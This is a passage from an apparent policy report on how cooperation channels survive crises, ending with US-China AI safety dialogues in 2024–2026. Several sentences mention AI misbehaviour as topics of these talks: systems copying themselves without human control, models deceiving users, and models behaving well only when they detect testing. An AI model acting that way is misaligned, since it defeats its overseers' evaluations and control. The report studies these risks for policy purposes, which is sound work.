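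Two cases count against the legal explanation. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea, which gives governments scientific advice on Atlantic fish stocks, also rests on a treaty. It can decide by majority, and on 30 March 2022 its members voted by 18 to 1, with one abstention, to suspend all Russian participation. Even when a treaty makes it hard to remove a member, the work can stop. The three agreements that came out of the Arctic Council are still in force for all eight countries, but they lay idle after the invasion because they depended on the council to run them. In 2019 the parties to the science agreement had decided that whoever chaired the council would also convene their meetings, which was convenient but made the agreement dependent on the council. *Polar Law after the Invasion of Ukraine* (2023) reports that nobody is known to have asked for research access under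 the agreement between the invasion and May 2023.

Russia chaired the Arctic Council in 2022, so delegates from the other seven members would have been guests at meetings run by Russian officials, a difficulty they mentioned in their statement. This may explain why they broke off so completely when Canada's response in 2014 had been so mild, although the 2022 invasion was also far larger. But two neighbouring forums that Russia did not chair cut it off in the same fortnight. The other members of the Council of the Baltic Sea States, chaired by Norway, suspended Russia on 3 March. The Nordic countries and the European Commission suspended joint activities with Russia in the Barents Euro-Arctic Council, chaired by Finland, on 9 March. The Arctic Council's ban on political contact has also outlasted Russia's chairmanship by more than three years.

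The venue explains even less, because the seven could have avoided Russian soil by meeting Russia online in 2022, as their experts have done since 2024. Most of the Russian delegation joined the Antarctic meeting in Berlin by video, which avoided a fight over visas.

The consensus rule protected Russia's seat in both bodies but could not make other members meet with Russia. The Baltic council also works by consensus, and its other members suspended Russia anyway. Russia was almost as isolated in Berlin as in the Arctic Council. Seven of the eight Arctic Council members (88 percent) condemned the invasion, and 23 of the 29 voting members in Berlin (79 percent) joined the statement against it. Ukraine's presence in Berlin does seem to be an important difference. Ukraine has a vote on Antarctica and sent seven delegates, so its allies could support it by attending, whereas the Arctic Council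 had no Ukrainian delegation.

The remaining difference is what was at stake. No other body could take over the Antarctic bargain on claims and mining if the meetings collapsed, and Norway has a claim of its own there. Hardly anyone disputes who owns the land in the Arctic, and governments take their seabed claims to a United Nations commission. Russia kept to that commission's procedure after the invasion. When the commission found Russia's evidence for one undersea ridge insufficient in February 2023, Russia submitted a revised claim ten days later. Without the council, the seven lost mostly joint monitoring and environmental work. That loss was large, since Russia makes up about half of the region, but it would come slowly.

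The same governments kept cooperating where they would soon have felt the loss. In November 2022 Norway and Russia agreed online on the year's fishing quotas for the Barents Sea. Finland kept up its yearly meeting with Russia on the rivers that cross their border, though it moved the meeting online, cut the agenda to essentials and dropped the sixtieth-anniversary celebrations. It also kept discussing the water level of Lake Inari, which lies in Finland but which Russia regulates with a dam. When the Atlantic fisheries council suspended Russia, Norwegian and Russian scientists began assessing their shared cod stocks without it. All these arrangements rest on treaties, but so do the idle ones on search and rescue, oil spills and science, so having a treaty cannot explain why cooperation on fish and rivers continued. Daily need explains this better, and the treaties provided a way to meet it.

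RAND's *Arctic Governance Is in Trouble. The Antarctic Could Be Next* (2022) raised the possibility that the Antarctic system would follow, but so far it has not.

### Eight countermeasures in one day

On 5 August 2022, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced China's response to Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists three military contacts as cancelled: calls between regional commanders, yearly talks on defence policy, and meetings under a 1998 agreement at which officers review dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft. The same announcement suspended cooperation on illegal migrants, criminal cases, cross-border crime, drugs and climate change.

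The climate talks resumed first, after the two presidents met in Bali. The military contacts resumed only after the presidents met again near San Francisco in November 2023. Defence policy talks followed in January 2024, and the maritime safety officers met that April, twenty months after the cancellation. The regional commanders did not speak until September 2024.

The eight contacts were easy to cut. They had no outside host, and most took place only when both governments agreed on a date. Washington also wanted them more than Beijing did, at least in the military cases. American officials see regular talks as a way to keep a collision at sea from turning into a war, while many Chinese strategists think that some uncertainty discourages American patrols near their coast. So China could put pressure on the United States by cutting the contacts while losing little itself.

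The Chinese government was angry, but it chose with some care and kept some contacts whose loss would have hurt it more. Three weeks after the announcement, Chinese and American regulators signed an agreement that let American inspectors examine the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Without the agreement, those companies faced expulsion from the exchanges. In September, advisers from the Beijing and Atlanta flu laboratories helped choose the next vaccine strains as usual.

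### Nuclear security work in Russia

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure nuclear weapons and materials there through a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. American specialists spent two decades helping Russian sites install fences, sensors and systems to track material that a thief could turn into a bomb. Few other channels between the United States and Russia dealt with a danger both took so seriously.

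The order of events in 2014 matters because each side blamed the other. In March, after Russia seized Crimea, Washington restricted cooperation on nuclear energy and nuclear science but continued the security work. In December, Russian officials told their American counterparts in Moscow that Rosatom, the state nuclear company, would accept no more American help with physical security, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). American access to Rosatom's sites ended too. Washington had cut cooperation that Russia valued while keeping the security work it valued itself, and Moscow responded by ending most of that work.

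When *The Boston Globe* broke the story in January 2015, Rosatom denied that cooperation was over and pointed to joint work on returning highly enriched uranium to Russia from other countries, which did continue. In Interfax's *Russia's Rosatom ready to continue nuclear safety cooperation with US*, the company said that nuclear work should not depend on "situational changes in the political environment", and that the work would resume on the basis of equality. Some work also continued at institutes outside Rosatom, including the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium. But in October 2016 the Russian government suspended a 2013 agreement on joint nuclear research and ended work with the Americans on converting research reactors, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia suspends cooperation agreement with the United States*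 (2016) reports.

Many Americans who had worked on the programme thought it had failed because it was unequal. The United States paid, inspected and advised, and by 2014 Russia could afford its own fences and disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. *Rebuilding U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Cooperation*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, called for a "fully equal approach". That is probably right about the security work, which was already winding down before Crimea. It is less convincing as a general remedy, because the 2013 research agreement was more equal and Washington was the first to stop using it.

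### CERN and Russia

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, signed its first agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967. Their cooperation continued through the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. By 2022 Russian institutes had helped build the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main machine, and Russia had spent three decades as an observer on the CERN Council, where member governments sit.

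CERN's council suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March 2022. In June it said it intended to end cooperation when the current agreement expired. The following spring the teams running the experiments stopped printing the names of Russian institutes on their papers. In December 2023 the council decided not to renew the agreement, which ran for five years at a time and renewed automatically unless one party gave six months' notice (CERN, 2023). Cooperation with Russian institutes ended on 30 November 2024. Fewer than 350 scientists held posts at those institutes, according to The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024), and Russians working for institutes elsewhere could stay. The Russian foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable".

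CERN's agreement was better designed than the exchange agreement that Washington let expire in 1980, because it renewed automatically unless the governments decided to end it, but they did decide to end it. The automatic renewal gave Russian scientists 33 months after the invasion to finish work and hand over equipment, and gave the council time to reconsider. The council did not change its mind, because the war continued and the collider could run without the Russian scientists.

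CERN made one exception, keeping its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute gets most of its budget from Russia, but it is an international organisation with several member states. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes the exception as a focus of "both hope and controversy".

### The Space Station

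On the day of the invasion, Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency, asked on Twitter who would save the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if Washington blocked cooperation. He could make the threat because the station relied mainly on Russian engines to stay in orbit. But the Russian part of the station drew much of its electricity from American solar panels, so neither side could run the station alone for long.

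In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats without payment, with one American flying on each Russian spacecraft and one Russian on each American one. NASA said in DW's *US renews space flight cooperation with Russia for ISS* that the purpose was to keep the station operating safely. If an accident grounded one country's spacecraft, the other's would still carry someone who could run the grounded country's part of the station. The agencies extended the arrangement in 2023 and again in 2025, when SpaceNews' *NASA extends seat barter agreement with Roscosmos into 2027* (2025) also reported longer Russian missions. A general 1992 agreement on space between the two governments gave the flights their own legal basis.

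Not every joint space project survived. On 17 March 2022 the European Space Agency gave up its plan to launch a Mars rover with Russia that September, and it later ended the rover partnership. It kept working with the same Russian partner on the Space Station. Cancelling the launch delayed the rover by years and cost Europe a good deal of money, but the rover, unlike the station, had no crew.

The mutual dependence was partly deliberate. When the United States invited Russia to join the station in 1993, one aim was to give Russian rocket engineers a reason not to sell their skills elsewhere. Engineers then divided the essential functions between the partners. The arrangement was expensive, and American critics complained from the beginning about relying on Russia, but it meant that neither government could abandon the station in 2022.

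### The eight features side by side

The table rates each channel on the eight protective features. "Part" means the feature was weak, covered only some of the work or protected only one side. A shared product gets "Yes" only if both sides needed it.

| Channel and crisis | Personal capacity | Shelving clause | Narrow remit | Separate footing | Standing schedule | Counted reciprocity | Shared product | Partial suspension | Outcome |
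|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pugwash, 1968 | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No | Open |
| Dartmouth Conference, 1962 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Open, little technical content |
| Academies' arms control committee, 1980–82 | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No | No | Open |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1982 and 2022 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Open |
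| Seasonal flu network, 2025–26 | No | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Open, fewer samples |
| Space Station, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Open |
| Academy exchange, 1980 | Part | No | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | No | Yes | Visits continued, workshops stopped |
| Seismic stations, 1987 | Part | No | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes | Interrupted, then resumed |
| H5N1 samples from Indonesia, 2007 | No | No | Yes | Part | No | No | Part | No | Closed, new terms in 2011 |
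| US-China science agreement, 2023–24 | No | No | Part | Part | No | No | No | No | Lapsed, renewed in narrower form |
| Arctic Council, 2022 | No | No | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Closed, online technical work since 2024 |
| US-China climate talks, 2022 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Closed for three months |
| US-China maritime safety talks, 2022 | No | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Closed for 20 months |
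| US-Russian nuclear security work, 2014 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Part | Yes | Mostly closed |
| CERN and Russia, 2022–24 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Closed |

Of the features compared, a narrow remit has the strongest theoretical case but the least support from these channels. Five of the seven that closed had one, as did four of the six that stayed open. A narrow remit probably helps a channel do useful work and may keep disputes out of its meetings, but governments can still cut the channel off from outside.

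Participants could also stop part of a channel both in cases where it stayed open and in cases where it closed. The delegates who walked out on the Russian speech in Berlin came back afterwards because they wanted the rest of the meeting. CERN's governments had no similar reason to reverse their first small measure, so it led to larger ones.

Separate footing and a standing schedule were more common among the channels that stayed open. Five of the six open channels had a fully separate footing, compared with two of the seven closed ones, and four of the open channels had a standing schedule, compared with two of the closed ones. The CERN channel had both and still closed. These features delay closure, which helps if the anger passes but does little if the war goes on for years.

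None of the closed channels produced something both sides needed equally. Five produced something useful that one side could do without or get elsewhere. Indonesia expected to receive little vaccine, Russia could buy its own fences, and CERN could find other physicists. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but also the one most prone to hindsight bias, because it is easy to conclude that a government did not need a product after it has given the product up.

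All seven closed channels lacked counted reciprocity, but so did four of the six open ones, so a channel can survive without it. Only the Antarctic Treaty has a full shelving clause, and one case is weak evidence. Personal capacity has two successes and no failures, but the table includes no unofficial dialogue that closed for good. Such closures are harder to find because governments usually announce when they close an official channel, whereas the organisers of an unofficial dialogue stop sending invitations and nobody writes its history. Pugwash lost its Chinese members after 1960 and Dartmouth had a gap from 1964 to 1969, so personal capacity did not always work.

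The features seem to protect channels in combination. Pugwash and Dartmouth combined personal capacity with a separate footing, while the Space Station and the flu network combined a shared product with a standing schedule. Without a product both sides needed, a schedule was not enough to keep the Arctic Council open, and a separate footing was not enough to keep the nuclear security work going. The Antarctic Treaty survived with a third combination, in which the clause shelving territorial claims gave the claimants a reason to value the rest of the treaty.

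### Design or political will

The table has 15 rows, while its eight features, each present or absent, allow 256 combinations. The rows are also not independent, since four concern the 2022 invasion and two come from the same Chinese announcement. We could learn little from a statistical test on so few cases, and changing two or three of the less certain entries would alter some of the counts above.

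The features also tend to occur together. A treaty usually brings a fixed meeting, a budget and a defined subject, so it is hard to tell which of the four kept a channel open. The Arctic evidence helps a little, since it includes treaties that worked and treaties that went unused.

A more serious objection is that governments protect what they already value. They gave the Antarctic a treaty because they cared about the claims, and they built the Space Station carefully because they wanted it. Perhaps the same political will produces both the careful design and the survival, in which case copying the design for a channel that governments have little interest in would achieve nothing. The closed channels give this some support, because CERN's well-made agreement ended once its member governments no longer wanted it.

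A channel's design can still have an effect of its own. One kind of evidence that could show this is a pair of channels with the same partners, crisis and subject but a different legal footing. Dubna and other Russian institutes come close to being such a pair. Their physicists did much the same work, but Dubna's international status and separate agreement gave CERN's governments a reason to treat it differently. The comparison is imperfect because Dubna's other member states also had a stake in the outcome.

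Renewal dates offer another test, since nobody in 2018 or 2019 chose an expiry date with a future crisis in mind. If design matters, agreements that happen to expire during a crisis should end more often than similar ones with years left to run. The American exchange agreement of 1980, the US-China science agreement and CERN's agreement with Russia all fit this pattern, but the test also requires a count of the agreements that were quietly renewed during a crisis.

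The most direct evidence would be records of officials who wanted to cut a channel but found that they could not, or that they were unwilling to accept the consequences. The Berlin meeting provides a hint of this. The Odessa Journal's *Delegations from 25 Antarctic countries left the hall* reports that the American representative announced that the United States intended to end its 2012 memorandum with Russia on Antarctic cooperation and to block Russians from chairing any working group under the treaty. The Americans plainly wanted to punish Russia in Antarctica, and they chose measures that would not break the treaty. Their internal papers from that spring, when they become public, should show whether anyone proposed staying away from Berlin and what the lawyers said.

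## Unofficial US-China dialogues on AI safety

American and Chinese experts had been discussing AI and national security for more than four years when their governments first held talks on AI in May 2024. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing opened a Track II dialogue in October 2019, and other groups followed. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing that works on AI safety, counts twelve Track II dialogues between China and the West, according to Kimmel, a former American diplomat who has studied AI talks at the research group GovAI. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review gives a similar total, a dozen since 2023, but includes Track 1.5 meetings. Both counts cover the whole West, so some of the dialogues may not involve Americans, though the four in this table do.

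| Dialogue | Who runs it and who attends | Meetings | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI in national security | Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy; nearly 40 experts | At least twelve rounds since October 2019 | Glossary of AI terms |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Safe AI Forum, based in the United States, with local hosts; leading AI scientists | Ditchley Park in England (October 2023), Beijing (March 2024), Venice, Shanghai (July 2025), London | Joint statements, one listing five "red lines" |
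| Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy | National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund; former officials, academics, business people | Eighth round in Beijing, 28–31 October 2025 | Recommendations to both governments |
| China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue | Chinese agencies and think tanks; the Asia Society and other Americans | Third meeting in Beijing, 25 August 2026 | General proposals on cooperation |

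The details of the first two come mostly from China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a runner-up in an essay contest. Its sources for the twelve rounds date from 2024, so the current number is probably higher.

### What the meetings produced

Brookings and Tsinghua published their glossary in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. It gives American and Chinese definitions of each term side by side, without trying to merge them. Such a glossary is needed because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, as participants noted in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Two officials could therefore agree that AI safety is urgent while one means models that help terrorists make a virus and the other means chatbots that spread banned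 opinions.

At the Beijing session of the International Dialogues, scientists from both countries agreed on five things that should never happen, including an AI system copying itself without human control and AI helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai session dealt with models that deceive the people using them. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended the Shanghai session.

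In October 2025 the digital economy group, which covers much more than AI, proposed that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres and that the governments start talks on methods of testing models. The group thought a realistic early goal was to make the two countries' test results comparable, without requiring identical tests. An article on China-US Focus describes the simulations of crises involving AI in past expert exchanges as especially valuable.

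### What governments took up

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, credit the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to lay the groundwork for the 2024 official talks. They do not explain how, and both have written for Brookings. The claim is plausible because the dialogue had given each side several years to learn what worried the other. But even if the dialogue helped bring the governments together, it did not give them a common agenda. Ryan Hass, one of its American participants, called the official meeting "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because the two delegations arrived with different ideas of what they were there to discuss.

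The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, similarly claims in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the International Dialogues' statements from Ditchley Park and Beijing informed later official negotiations. An official text that repeated one of the red lines would be better evidence.

The two governments later did some of what participants in the dialogues had recommended. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, who takes part in the dialogue with Brookings, proposed in May 2026 that the two countries set up a way to communicate about AI incidents, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In September the governments agreed to create one. But in April the American company Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and MacCarthy and Schonander (2026),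 in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call this the turning point in efforts to restart official talks. Governments alarmed by the announcement might have thought of such a channel without the dialogues.

Ideas from the dialogues can reach the government more directly in China than in the United States. Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan all belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes this network, which began work in February 2025, as China's self-declared counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include agencies with direct government ties. In the United States, according to China Focus, the people who attend the dialogues and the people who brief Congress on AI mostly move in separate circles, and nobody is responsible for passing the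 glossary to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes federal technical standards.

It is also unclear whom an American participant should brief. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine federal bodies with some part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models. It describes China's ministries in much the same way.

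### Meeting through the trade war

The digital economy dialogue is the clearest test of whether these meetings continue when relations worsen, because the dates of two successive rounds are public. The seventh round took place in October 2024. Over the following year, the Trump administration raised tariffs on Chinese goods and added more Chinese companies to its trade blacklist, while China began requiring licences to export some of the rare earth metals and magnets that American chip and weapons makers need. The eighth round still took place, in Beijing in October 2025.

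Both delegations attended and discussed the subjects their governments were fighting over. The Chinese side acknowledged that controls on rare earths could reduce China's market share. Both sides expected American limits on advanced chips to continue, and participants argued that heat, energy and cooling now constrained computing capacity more than circuit size did. This was enough technical discussion to count the dialogue as having stayed open.

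The timing was lucky, though. President Trump and President Xi met in South Korea the same week and postponed several of the measures they had threatened, so neither government had much reason to disrupt a private meeting. Convening one would have been harder in April 2025, when each country's tariffs on the other passed 100 percent.

Relations worsened again in the summer of 2026. Washington accused Chinese companies of stealing from American AI models by distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, and threatened sanctions. Beijing accused Washington of using Cold War methods to hold back Chinese AI. Yet the Track 1.5 group met in Beijing on 25 August to discuss AI, trade and political trust, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reported that the unofficial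 talks were active that September.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has the longest record, and it continued through the pandemic, the first trade war and the Taiwan crisis of 2022. China Focus does not date the rounds, however, so it is unclear from its account whether any were delayed. David Edelman, a former US official who attends for Brookings, told Brookings that the dialogue rests on mutual interest rather than trust. Both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and that an accident involving AI could start a war between them. Hass added that progress is "very jagged", and that some meetings seem to achieve nothing before one achieves a lot.

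### The eight features in the AI dialogues

Participation in a personal capacity is the best established of the eight protective features. Edelman valued Track II talks because governments keep "total deniability" about the results. The digital economy sessions are off the record, but the organisers publish a list of delegates, and scientists sign the statements of the International Dialogues by name. Attendance is therefore public even when individual remarks are private. The claim to speak personally is less convincing from Chinese participants, because Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese colleague at a state body is giving a personal view.

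None of these dialogues has a written clause for shelving disputes. The glossary sets aside disagreements over terms on a small scale, since each side can print the other's definition without accepting it.

The dialogues vary widely in scope. The International Dialogues cover only technical risks, and the Brookings–Tsinghua group covers only AI in national security. The digital economy group also covers chips, tariffs and mobile networks, but it still survived 2025.

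Most of the dialogues also operate separately from the official talks. Private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, pay for the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings, and philanthropies such as Open Philanthropy support much of the other unofficial work on AI safety. The Track 1.5 group is more vulnerable to a freeze in the official talks because Chinese government agencies take part in it. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates proposed formally linking Track II talks to future official ones. That might help their ideas reach officials, but it would also make it easier for a freeze in the official talks to spread to Track II.

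The dialogues meet on loose schedules. The digital economy group met in October two years in a row, while the International Dialogues have met five times at irregular intervals and the Track 1.5 group three times since 2023. Nobody counts visits or papers to keep the exchange even. The dialogues also have little shared product. The glossary and the red lines are useful, but they are public, so a government that barred its experts from attending could still download them.

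A government could in principle keep its experts away from one dialogue and let the others meet. But dialogues can share members. Xiao Qian belonged to both the Chinese delegation to the digital economy talks and the Brookings–Tsinghua group, so a ban on one person's travel could weaken two dialogues.

### Companies, closed models and visas

During the Cold War, the two governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed most of the people who understood them. Private companies, by contrast, build the leading AI models, and their staff know things about them that professors and retired officials do not. The American delegation in October 2025 had eight members, drawn from universities, investment firms, an insurer, a consultancy, a trade association and the National Committee itself, and none worked for a company that develops leading models. The group seems to have seen the problem, since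 it recommended that the leading laboratories and safety experts hold a separate dialogue on loss of control.

A few companies have taken part elsewhere. *Topics for track IIs*, from the American think tank IAPS, mentions corporate signatories of the 2024 red lines statement, though it found fewer warnings of catastrophe from the heads of Chinese AI companies than from the heads of American ones.

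Chinese and American researchers have unequal access to each other's models. Almost all Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and examine them, and American researchers do. One evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did. The strongest American models are closed. Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use its model Mythos, and none of the roughly 150 organisations it allowed to use Mythos to find flaws in their own software were Chinese. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, and MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July that only approved American users could use the most capable one.

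An American at one of these meetings may have tested the Chinese model under discussion, while a Chinese participant has to rely on what the Americans report about American models. In 1987, by contrast, Soviet and American seismologists could read the same traces from the same instruments. Unfortunately, the imbalance might shrink because Americans lose access to Chinese models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) mentions public reports that Beijing is considering export restrictions on its own advanced models.

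Participants also have to be careful about what they reveal. IAPS warns that they could spread knowledge that makes AI more useful for attacks or accidentally disclose their own country's capabilities. For example, explaining how to test whether a model can design a pathogen may teach the listener how to get the model to design one.

Laws and official advice limit who attends the dialogues. The digital economy group asked Washington to make it easier for Chinese scholars to get visas for conferences on chips and AI, and to stop denying visas without good reason. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities were advising leaders of AI companies to avoid trips to the United States.

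The US Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled American technology without a licence. In March 2025 the Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a month after researchers there had helped launch China's AI safety network. The list does not forbid conversation, and published research is exempt from the controls, but an American scientist might need a licence to give the academy an unpublished testing method.

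Pugwash dealt with its German visa problem by moving its conferences to countries that would admit everyone. The International Dialogues have met in England, Italy and China but never in the United States. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that another group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024. Meeting in a third country solves the visa problem but does not help a researcher whose own government advises against the trip.

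### The sceptics and "safety in parallel"

People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less of AI talks than people who attend the unofficial ones. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official talks, some of them from Siddiqui (2025), a paper on promising subjects for US-China dialogue. Both groups thought the topics were important. The former officials thought productive talks were more likely than not on only two, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was small and consisted of people Kimmel knew or found through referrals, but the gap is what one would expect if optimists are more likely to take part in unofficial meetings.

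Some sceptics doubt China's motives. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who argues that Beijing worries mainly about falling further behind the United States and much less about terrorists with dangerous AI models. On this view, China gains from long talks that commit it to nothing, because they make it look responsible while its companies catch up. By the same reasoning, unofficial talks would be worse still, since nobody in them can make commitments.

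Kyle Chan of Brookings argued in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that an official dialogue matters because it shows Chinese experts that the leadership approves of the subject. Track II participants cannot supply that approval themselves, and they may lose it.

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, writes that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and that trust is unrealistic. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own AI safer for its own reasons, whatever the other does. The two countries would use official talks and unofficial (Track II) meetings to share warnings of new threats and ways of testing for them.

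At a Brookings event in October 2026, Sheehan raised the problem of models that behave well only when they can tell they are being tested. If an American laboratory found this in a model and explained how to detect it, a Chinese company would have a selfish reason to use the method, because it could not trust its own safety tests otherwise. Neither side would have to verify a promise made by the other. Sheehan would share a technique that made models 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, even with an adversary. Measuring either percentage would be difficult, however, and a rival's military might care only about the gain in capability.

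Sheehan also expects the meetings to reduce fear. An American cannot check a Chinese official's assurance that Beijing takes a risk seriously, but a few hours of technical questions usually reveal whether the other side has thought about it. That answers part of McGuire's objection. A dialogue can be worth attending even if the other side came mainly to catch up, as long as it also wants to keep control of its own models. China already requires companies to register and test models, although regulators designed the early rules mostly to control what AI published online.

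Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for looser controls on chips, since grudging concessions would not make anyone's models safer. Keeping chips out of the bargain also leaves a government with less to withdraw during a dispute over something else. The weakness of the parallel approach is that a company that knows how to test a model may still skip the tests if it thinks a rival is about to release first, since nobody has agreed to wait. Sheehan concedes that the approach may prove insufficient, depending on how the technology develops.

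## The official US-China dialogue on AI

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The talks went ahead even though Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells and semiconductors the same day. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American team, and the foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese one.

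The mismatch showed in the discussion, where the Americans raised technical risks and the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Washington afterwards called the talks "candid and constructive" and Beijing called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Ryan Hass called them "shambolic", which looks fairer, because no second session took place before Biden left office in January 2025. The two sides had never agreed on what to discuss, and the American election left little time to try again.

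On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' firmest agreement on AI during the Biden years, and it came from the presidents, six months after the only working session. The agreement included no way to check compliance and did not schedule further meetings.

### Three summits in 2026

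President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two presidents had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CGTN, *China and US agree to launch intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In June the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the biggest risk AI posed to the United States was China getting ahead (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026).

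The talks that the US and China held in Manhattan on 20 September covered AI but were not devoted exclusively to it. China's commerce ministry described them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which were in their eighth round (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Early in September, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) had cited sources who said Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump's return to office.

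According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang in a room borrowed from JPMorgan. The Americans proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Li called the talks "not bad", but Beijing did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

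Xi spent 23 to 25 September in Washington, and both governments then announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The White House wrote in a fact sheet that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the next round would be in November.

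Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. *Xi Jinping Meets US President Trump* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel. The next day Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That would extend the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons, but only the American side has described the agreement in those terms. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, instead uses the phrase "minimum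 guardrails", which is also missing from Xinhua's account.

None of these accounts reports that officials held the AI session promised for November. The Korea Times suggested in September that the promise referred to the Shenzhen summit itself. If so, the governments met their deadline, but they discussed AI in the same hour as tariffs, farm goods, energy and Taiwan. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

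### Two names and two agendas

The White House calls the new forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, while China's foreign ministry calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes intelligence sound fake, and the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. Chinese official statements have not adopted the term. In Xinhua's account of what the two said in Shenzhen, Xi talks about artificial intelligence and Trump about super intelligence.

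The difference in names matters because researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. An official deciding whether a mistake by an ordinary chatbot is an "SI incident" could reasonably answer either way.

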